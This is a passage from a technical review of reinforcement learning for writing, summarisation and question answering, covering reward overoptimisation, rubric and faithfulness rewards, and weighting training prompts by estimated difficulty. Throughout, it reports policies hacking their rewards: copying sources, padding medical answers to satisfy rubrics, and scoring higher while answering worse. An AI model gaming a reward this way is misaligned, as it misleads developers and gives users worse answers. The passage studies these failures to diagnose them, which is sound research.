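| Jia and colleagues | Supervised model | 28.3 | 63.9 | 7.8 |
| Jia and colleagues | GRPO on a scalar reward | 16.9 | 72.3 | 10.8 |

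The last row is based on 28 wins and 18 losses in 166 comparisons, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance nearly one time in five. Jia and colleagues changed the training algorithm as well as the reward. Their method, BRPO, uses a randomly chosen rollout as the reference, as the story system does, and drops a prompt if nearly all or nearly none of the rollouts beat that reference.

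This filter mostly measures luck, not difficulty. With 16 rollouts, it drops a prompt if at most 3 or at least 13 of them beat the reference. If the judge ranked the rollouts consistently, the reference would be equally likely to hold any of the 16 ranks, and 7 of those ranks would trigger the filter. It would therefore drop about 44% of prompts regardless of their difficulty.

Some requirements of a writing task are checkable, such as a word limit or a compulsory opening sentence. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, combined a scalar writing score with a language model's verdict on whether a response met every such constraint. If k of n rollouts break a constraint, they subtract a penalty from those rollouts' scores of at least

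δ = (n(r_max + γ) − Σrᵢ) / (n − k)

where r_max is the highest score among the rule-breakers and γ is a chosen margin. This puts every rule-breaker at least γ below the group's new average. Suppose three texts score 7, 8 and 4, the second is too long, and γ is 1. The penalty is then 4, the scores become 7, 4 and 4, and only the first text is above the average of 5.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored Qwen2.5-32B's responses to WritingBench. Claude Opus 4 compared its responses to the prompts in a second test, WriteEval, with reference answers chosen by human experts. A third test, IFEval, measures compliance with checkable instructions. The reward came from Tencent's Hunyuan model, so the two Claude judges were not closely related to the reward model.

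| Reward | WritingBench score | Wins on WriteEval (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.14 | 3.9 | 83.4 |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 8.0 | 80.4 |
| Constraints only | 5.73 | 1.2 | 82.8 |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.4 | 84.0 |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6 | 86.7 |

The text of *RLMR* gives 6.35, not 7.05, for the writing score alone. Its human evaluation results are also unclear. The abstract reports a win rate of 72.75%, but in pairwise comparisons on 200 prompts, with ties allowed, RLMR won 45.5% of the time against the writing score alone and 33.5% against the average of the two rewards.

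Training on the writing score alone produced the highest writing score and the clearest signs of overoptimisation. Responses grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average, and the model followed instructions less well than the original model did. Training on the constraints alone made the writing worse. A pass rate based on constraints would be easy to measure, but following constraints is a different skill from writing well.

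RLMR also filters prompts partly by learned scores. It drops a group of rollouts if all of them score above a high threshold, all score below a low one, or all break a constraint. Without the filter, the WritingBench score fell from 7.93 to 7.34 and the WriteEval win rate from 11.6% to 9.3%, while the IFEval score rose slightly. The WriteEval difference is about 20 of 890 prompts in what appears to be a single run, so this is weak evidence that a learned difficulty filter helps. Prompt offsets can also still distort a filter that uses fixed thresholds.

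### Higher scores and worse answers

The standard demonstration of overoptimisation is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a large reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. The policies' scores from the smaller models kept rising, but their scores from the large model peaked and then fell.

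Rubrics don't prevent this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions, with a reward equal to the weighted share of rubric criteria that each answer met. Doubao-mini judged the answers against the criteria during training, and a stronger language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged the finished policy on two measures. *Coverage*, the score on rubrics like those used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. *Appropriateness*, the score on physician-written criteria held out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

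Two judges that compared answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of pairs. A judge from the same family as the training judge recorded a smaller drop in appropriateness, so a developer who relied on it to evaluate the policy would have underestimated the damage.

A weighted sum lets many easy points make up for one serious omission. Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. After training, the model wrote answers four times as long. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was more than 10,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

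Changing how the criteria were combined improved appropriateness more than shortening the answers did. When the researchers grouped the same criteria into dimensions and gave credit only if every criterion in a dimension was met, appropriateness finished at 34.9 instead of 26.0. Halving the maximum length raised it to 27.1. But a strict standard can leave difficulty weighting with fewer usable prompts. When a single dimension combined all the criteria, every rollout received the same reward in about two thirds of the rollout groups, so difficulty weighting would have given those prompts no weight.

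The same kind of reward improved results in writing. On 200 prompts per subject, appropriateness rose by 16.0 points in writing but fell by 28.9 in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue. The two judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained writer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* doesn't settle why, but suggests that writers may blend extra material into a text instead of appending it. The medical result therefore shows a risk of weighted sums, but doesn't predict the same decline in stories. However, no human readers judged the writing, and the unreadable text in *Writing-Zero* shows that training can also go wrong in creative writing.

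### How faithfulness rewards teach copying

For summaries, the obvious checkable reward is the share of sentences that the source supports. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward for a related task, answering questions from retrieved passages, with a small language model checking each sentence. The other measures below don't depend on that checker. Copy share is the percentage of words inside passages copied verbatim, and exact match measures whether answers contain the correct facts.

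| Training | Faithfulness reward (%) | Copy share (%) | Average words | Refusals (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum by making the model copy more and write very little. Before training, sentences that the model wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as sentences it copied. If ρ is the share of sentences copied, and s_a and s_c are the shares of original and copied sentences that the source supports, then

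reward = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

Since s_c is larger than s_a, every extra copied sentence raises the reward even if the model's own sentences become no more reliable. The penalties only changed how the model exploited the reward. A penalty for drifting from the starting model led to more refusals and emptier answers, and a penalty for copying made the model decline most questions.

Pham and colleagues got better results by giving credit only to supported sentences that the model had written itself and that said more than the question did. They also compared individual sentences instead of whole answers. Across four models and five datasets, the median error rate of original sentences fell by 38%, and the median number of supported ones rose by 46%. Copying fell below its starting level. The resulting policy scored 90.6% on the ordinary faithfulness reward, slightly below the 92.7% for GRPO with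 a drift penalty, but two language-model judges preferred its answers about 56% of the time.

The formula applies equally to summaries. Pham and colleagues cite earlier work in which faithfulness metrics gave higher scores to summaries that copied their sources. Copying is less clearly a fault in a summary, since a few copied sentences can make a good one if they also meet a coverage requirement.

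### When exploitation looks like mastery

A policy that exploits its reward also distorts any difficulty weight computed from that reward. If a developer had treated the average faithfulness reward in the GRPO run as the pass rate p, the weight p(1 − p) would have fallen from 0.112 to 0.011 as the reward rose from 0.871 to 0.989. The prompts would have lost nine tenths of their weight because they looked mastered, even though exact match fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. With exact match as the pass rate, the weight would have fallen only from 0.25 to 0.20. These figures are averages over many prompts, but the same thing can happen on each prompt.

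Below one half, a rising score increases the weight instead. Medical coverage rose from 0.266 to 0.321, which would have increased the weight from 0.20 to 0.22 as the answers got worse. A hard prompt whose reward is easy to exploit would therefore get more training at first and lose its weight only after the policy had learned to exploit it.

With GRPO, losing that weight limits further exploitation on the same prompt, because identical scores give every response an advantage of zero. But it doesn't undo what the policy has learned, and it shifts training towards prompts where the trick can still raise the score.

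PACED is less exposed to reward hacking because its student is trained to imitate a teacher, not to maximise the reward model's score. The student's scores could still rise for the wrong reasons. If the teacher writes long, ornate stories and the reward model overrates them, the student's scores will improve as soon as it picks up the style. The prompt's weight would then fall, reducing the teacher's influence on that prompt before the student had learned to plot a story.

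Weights measured once before training avoid this drift, but they go out of date as the policy improves. A developer who updates the weights could estimate difficulty with a separate scorer that isn't used in the reward, and check a sample of the prompts the policy appears to have mastered against human judgments. The separate scorer should come from a different model family than the training judge, since the medical results show that a scorer from the same family can miss part of the decline.

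## Choosing and adapting training prompts by learned estimates of difficulty

No published trial appears to have weighted writing or summarisation prompts by p(1 − p), or a similar curve, using a learned scorer's estimate of p. Several related trials either drop prompts that look too easy or too hard, as RLMR's filter does, or make a prompt harder once the policy handles it well. *QUBRIC* (2026) comes closest to such a trial in method. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence from writing tasks.

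### Filtering by an estimated pass rate

*QUBRIC* describes reinforcement learning on prompts that each come with a rubric. Before training, its developers estimated the starting policy's pass rate on every prompt and kept the prompts with rates between 20% and 50%. They reasoned that the policy learns easier prompts almost immediately, while very hard ones give sparse and unusually noisy rewards. To test this choice, they retrained on prompts from two other pass-rate ranges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the results on two parts of ArenaHard, a test of general requests, and on PLawBench.

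| Pass rates kept | Prompts | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| 10–30% | 3,500 | 69.9 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
| 20–50% | 8,000 | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| 40–60% | 7,600 | 70.3 | 37.1 | 42.9 |

The 10–30% band did worst on creative writing, but it had fewer than half as many prompts as either of the others. The 20–50% and 40–60% bands are nearly equal in size, so comparing them is fairer. The harder of the two scored 2.4 points higher on creative writing and 1.6 points lower on PLawBench. If prompts are spread evenly within each band, p(1 − p) averages 0.22 for the 20–50% band and 0.25 for the 40–60% band. The curve therefore predicts little difference between them, which is roughly what happened. No run used unfiltered prompts, so the comparison doesn't measure the gain from filtering.

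*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) uses p(1 − p) to allocate computing time during training. The policy first writes a few pilot rollouts per prompt, and only prompts whose pilot success rate passes a filter get the remaining rollouts. The filter drops nearly solved prompts but keeps hard ones with rare successes, on the grounds that their variance is about to rise. The paper states that any numerical reward would work but focuses on 0/1 rewards. A learned score would make the pilot stage much less reliable. For example, with four pilot rollouts and normally distributed scores, the standard deviation of the variance estimate is 82% of the true variance, even before accounting for scoring errors.

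A cruder approach is to keep the prompts with the lowest average scores. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports no improvement from adding newly collected prompts to the training set. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, the score for a response as good as the reference. The paper's selection method, Pre-PPO, picks low-scoring prompts, which the paper considers harder and less open to reward hacking.

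Pre-PPO normalises scores within each domain, such as mathematics or writing, because score distributions differ between domains. This removes any offset shared by a whole domain, so the method won't select mostly stories just because the reward model gives fiction lower scores. But it also removes real differences in difficulty between domains, and it does not correct offsets between individual story prompts.

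### Making prompts harder when responses look alike

In *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit prompts during training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on about 4,000 requests from real chatbot conversations, and Qwen3-8B scored each rollout against a rubric for the request. Qwen3-8B also acted as a tutor at the start of each of three passes over the data. It read two rollouts for each request and judged whether they differed in quality. When it found no difference, it added a constraint to the request and matching criteria to the rubric.

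In one example, every rollout for a workplace email about sick leave scored 100. The tutor then required the email to name the company policy on doctor's notes. Scored on the original criteria alone, the new rollouts averaged 92.5, and the standard deviation rose from zero to 14.9, which gave GRPO differences in score to learn from.

The tutored policy averaged 51.96 on five metrics from three instruction-following tests, with GPT-5-mini as judge. The policy trained on the fixed requests averaged 50.51, and the untrained model averaged 49.12. A second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also ranked the tutored policy first.

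The main competing method was EVA, which came earlier and measures the gap between the highest and lowest scores among a prompt's rollouts. It treats a large gap as a sign that the prompt is informative, then completely rewrites the selected prompts. Like the variance, this gap is unaffected by the prompt offset but depends on the scale of the scores.

EVA averaged 51.04. The original version used a scalar reward model, but Kim and colleagues re-implemented it with rubric scores, so its lower result isn't evidence against scalar scores. Part of the difference comes from how the tutor edits prompts. When it rewrote whole prompts instead of adding to them, its average on three of the metrics fell from 43.19 to 42.88, compared with 42.50 for EVA.

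Further runs tested whether it matters which prompts get a constraint. The averages below cover the same three metrics.

| Requests given a constraint | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 42.02 |
| All | 42.13 |
| A random 28% | 42.82 |
| Those where a larger model's responses look alike (47%) | 42.81 |
| Those with a reward standard deviation below 3 | 42.54 |
| Those with the most similar wording or content | 42.61 |
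| Those where the policy's own responses look alike (28%) | 43.19 |

Adding constraints to a random 28% of requests gained 0.80 points over adding none, and letting the tutor choose gained only another 0.37. The published standard errors imply an error of about 0.3 points in the difference between two averages. Those standard errors come from five evaluations of one trained model, so they don't include variation between training runs. The evidence that the tutor chooses better than chance is therefore weak.

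The random control also does not isolate the effect of choosing prompts. In the random run, the tutor wrote each constraint from the request alone, whereas in the full method it could also see the policy's responses, so better constraints could explain some of the 0.37 points. The run with a larger model's responses was meant to show that the current policy's behaviour matters, but it also changed far more requests.

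The run that selected prompts by low reward variance is the closest to the variance-based weights discussed earlier. It scored slightly below random selection, though the difference is within the noise. These results give no evidence that the spread of learned scores identifies the right prompts to change.

The tutor's judgments agree with the rewards. Over eight rollouts, the requests it considered too easy had an average score of 90.8 and an average standard deviation of 6.2, compared with 78.2 and 10.0 for the rest. If those average scores were treated as pass rates, p(1 − p) would be 0.08 for the first group and 0.17 for the second, so a smooth weight would also move training away from the requests the tutor picked. The tutor also added constraints more often for stronger policies, from 8% of requests for a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 41% for a 4-billion-parameter model. But Qwen3-8B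 supplied both the judgments and the scores, so their agreement doesn't show that people would find the same requests easy.

These experiments provide little evidence about very difficult prompts. Before training, 91 of the 3,891 requests had no reward variance. Every rollout scored 100 on 84 of these, and no request received a score of zero on every rollout. A rubric that gives partial credit makes few prompts look impossible, so a developer who used its average score as p would mostly reduce the weight of easy prompts.

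The benefit for writing is also uncertain. On a creative-writing test, the tutored policy scored 5.38 for following instructions, compared with 5.21 after training on fixed requests. That score measures whether a story does what the prompt asked, which the added constraints train, but not how good the story is. Summarisation made up 25 of the 620 tasks in one of the three main tests and had no separate result.

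### Competing against stronger references

Lei and colleagues worked on long-form writing, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already had supervised training on writing. They chose prompts by how far this model's grades fell below those of stronger models, then adjusted each prompt's difficulty during training by changing the reference text that the policy's output had to beat.

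To choose prompts, they had four stronger language models and the policy each answer every prompt, and an LLM judge graded the answers. A prompt's *learning potential* is the best score among the stronger models minus the policy's score. They discarded prompts on which all the stronger models scored poorly, since those prompts may be faulty, and kept the ones with the highest learning potential. Any offset that the judge adds to every answer on a prompt cancels in the subtraction, but would remain if prompts were selected by the policy's low score alone.

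| Prompts used for training | Policy's initial score | Learning potential | WritingBench score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 84.20 | 3.64 | 85.91 |
| Lowest policy scores | 77.61 | 8.18 | 86.29 |
| Highest learning potential | 78.84 | 9.16 | 86.98 |

The model scored 83.71 before this training. Training on the full set gained 2.20 points, choosing prompts with low scores added 0.38, and choosing by learning potential added another 0.69. Each result had a standard deviation of about 0.25 across three evaluations, so the 0.69-point gain is probably larger than evaluation noise, though variation between training runs could still matter. This is the best evidence that a learned estimate of difficulty can help identify useful writing prompts. However, the rule doesn't favour prompts of medium difficulty. It sets no upper limit on how far the policy can trail a competitor, so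 it would keep a prompt on which the policy was hopelessly behind, provided some competitor did well.

During training, the reward was 1 if the policy's text beat the reference, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, so the choice of reference set the difficulty. The final score was 86.98 with references from Qwen-Plus and 86.80 with references that the policy had written before training. With the best available reference for each prompt, it was 82.51, lower than before training.

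Lei and colleagues argue that weak references can be harmful because the policy nearly always wins and the reward levels off, and that strong references can be harmful because wins become too rare. The scores support only the claim about strong references, since weak references lowered the scores by 0.18 points and the strongest lowered them by more than 4.

Scoring errors may help explain the asymmetry. Suppose the policy truly wins 5% of comparisons, and the judge mislabels a quarter of wins and a quarter of losses. The judge would then record a win 27.5% of the time, which looks like a promising level of difficulty. But 86% of those recorded wins would be mistakes, so the policy would mostly be learning from errors. If the policy truly won 95% of the time, 98% of the recorded wins would be genuine.

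Lei and colleagues avoided a fixed reference level by giving each prompt a list of references in order of quality, starting near the policy's own standard. When the policy beat one reference, it was compared with a better one the next time the prompt came up. This keeps the win rate away from 0 and 1 by changing the task, whereas weighting by p(1 − p) would leave the task unchanged and reduce its influence.

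The moving references averaged 84.49 across three writing tests, compared with 83.83 for a fixed two-stage schedule and 83.41 for no schedule. The gain is modest, and the method tracks difficulty only roughly. Training ran for about 400 steps of 32 responses each over 3,000 prompts, so the policy saw each prompt only about four times. The method moved to a stronger reference after a single win and never moved back to a weaker one.

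The judge agreed with people on 75% of comparisons. If it counted a quarter of true losses as wins, a prompt on which the policy always lost would have a 68% chance of at least one promotion in four attempts. The real chance is probably lower, because the judge tended to favour whichever text came first and Lei and colleagues always put the policy's text second.

### Changing the criteria

A developer can also keep the same prompts and raise the standard. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, a frozen copy of the starting model compares each pair of rollouts on one criterion at a time, such as plot or character. Training adds a new criterion every 100 steps and gives it half of the total weight, while the earlier criteria share the rest. As in the tournaments described earlier, the win rates don't show how difficult each prompt is, and every prompt follows the same schedule.

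The researchers chose 100 steps because, when they trained on a single criterion, performance on that criterion kept improving but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell. Changing the criteria is therefore mainly a defence against overoptimisation.

Three professional annotators compared 500 pairs of stories each and preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of comparisons, so any two of them agreed about 81% of the time. This is good evidence that the whole method improves stories, but the annotators didn't compare it with training on a fixed set of criteria.

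Automated comparisons do separate the parts. The win rates below are against the untrained model on FictionBench, with GPT-5.2 as judge.

| Reward | All criteria from the start (%) | Criteria added in stages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute rubric score | 57.5 | 55.7 |
| Comparisons between rollouts | 69.6 | 73.9 |

Adding criteria in stages gained 4.3 points with comparisons but lost 1.8 with absolute scores. On a second writing test, staging made almost no difference to the win rate against the untrained model (69.3% compared with 68.2%), but it raised the policy's Elo rating, which also reflects contests with other models, from 1195 to 1577. Three random orders of the criteria gave FictionBench win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, at least as high as the original order. Any benefit from staging therefore doesn't seem to depend on adding easy criteria before hard ones.

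Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, fit the criteria to the student more closely. Like PACED, their method trains a student from a teacher, but it needs only the teacher's text, not its token probabilities. For every prompt, a language model reads four teacher answers and eight student rollouts, then writes 4–12 criteria that the teacher tends to meet and the student tends to miss. Each rollout's reward in GRPO is the weighted share of these criteria that it meets.

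The same model also estimates the student's pass rate on the new rubric before the rollouts are scored. The instructions require this estimate to be below 0.5, so it is partly a target for how demanding the rubric should be. A developer who used it as the missing pass rate in the difficulty weight p(1 − p) could never record a prompt as mastered. The reward formula doesn't use the estimate, so Hong and colleagues' results don't show whether it is accurate or useful.

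Hong and colleagues test whether looking at the student's work helps. The full method raised the student's score on AIME 2024 from 24.2% to 65.0%, compared with 61.4% for rubrics based only on the teacher's answers and 62.5% for a single overall score from the teacher. They wrote the teacher-only rubrics once, before training, so the full method's 3.6-point advantage over those rubrics could come from seeing the student's rollouts or from updating the criteria as the student changed. The experiments cover mathematics, science and medicine, and leave open-ended tasks to future work.

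### Ordering comparisons for the reward model

The only one of these trials with a separate result for summarisation applies difficulty to the reward model's training data. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, trained reward models on preference pairs labelled by a language model instead of people. They measured the difficulty of a pair by the gap between the two responses' scores from an existing 70-billion-parameter reward model:

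Δr = |r(y₁) − r(y₂)|

On the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected, human labellers were more confident when the gap was larger. A language model's preference labels were also less accurate on the pairs that people found difficult. A small gap therefore indicates that a comparison is hard to judge and that its label is more likely to be wrong.

Scoring every pair takes a lot of work, so Lin and colleagues set the difficulty when they generated the pairs. For the easiest pairs, they asked the model for one good response and one bad one. For the hardest, they generated both responses from the same ordinary prompt. Intermediate pairs combined a response to the ordinary prompt with one that was deliberately good or bad. They trained a reward model on the pairs in order of difficulty, then used it to train a policy. GPT-4o compared the policy's summaries with the untrained model's.

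| Pairs and order | Gemma-1-2B wins (%) | LLaMA-3-8B wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, unsorted | 80 | 85 |
| Ordinary pairs, largest score gap first | 86 | 89 |
| Mixed pairs, easy to hard | 88 | 92 |
| Mixed pairs, stages in random order | 82 | 85 |
| Mixed pairs, hard to easy | 75 | 81 |

The first two rows use the same kind of pairs, so sorting by the score gap appears to have added 4 to 6 points. For the mixed pairs, the easy-to-hard order beat a random order by 6 to 7 points. The random order shuffled whole stages, not individual pairs, so the reward model may still have finished on an unhelpful block of data. A complete shuffle would be a better baseline.

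These gains come from a better reward model, since the policy's own prompts had no difficulty weights. The score gap also means something different in the two settings. Lin and colleagues treat two responses with similar scores as a hard case for the reward model, whereas Kim and colleagues take two similar responses as a sign that the prompt is too easy for the policy. Both can be true of the same prompt, because two excellent summaries are hard to rank. But two poor summaries are also hard to rank, and a developer can't tell from the gap alone which case applies.

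### How much comes from the reward

Most of these methods change the reward and the difficulty together. Their control runs allow a rough separation.

| Trial and measure | Gain from a different reward | Gain from managing difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues, WritingBench score | 2.48 (comparison with a reference instead of a grade) | 1.07 (selected prompts instead of the full set) |
| *Rubric Curriculum RL*, FictionBench win rate | 12.1 (comparisons instead of absolute scores) | 4.3 (criteria added in stages) |
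| Kim and colleagues, average of three metrics | 0.56 (criteria updated during training) | 0.37 (the tutor's choice instead of a random one) |

In all three, changing the reward produced the larger gain. The columns overlap somewhat, because comparing a text with a reference also sets how hard it is to earn a reward, and staged criteria are only loosely a form of difficulty management. Still, the first two rows make it risky to credit a full method's improvement to its choice of prompts, especially when the baseline uses grades.

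The benefit of selected prompts also depended on the training method. When Lei and colleagues used their selected prompts for supervised training on the high-quality references, the Qwen model's average over three writing tests fell from 82.17 to 82.00. Reinforcement learning on the same data raised it to 84.49.

A finer-grained reward can restore a learning signal without selecting prompts. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a model to rewrite search queries. They compared a 0/1 reward with one that combined graded search results and a rubric based on experts' judgments, using the same policy, number of rollouts and training budget. Only 6.5% of rollout groups had any variance in reward under the 0/1 scheme, compared with 44% under the graded one. Recall among the top three results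 improved by up to 6%.

Some of the apparent benefit of difficulty weighting could therefore come from replacing coarse verdicts with graded scores. This applies to GRPO but not to PACED, where a graded score would only change the weight.

To isolate the effect of p(1 − p) weighting, a developer would need to compare it with a run that shuffles the same weights among the prompts, keeping the reward, prompts and training budget fixed. The shuffled run would have as many heavily weighted prompts, but the weights would no longer reflect which prompts suit the policy. Kim and colleagues' random-selection run is the closest comparison so far, and the tutor outperformed it by only about as much as the evaluation noise.
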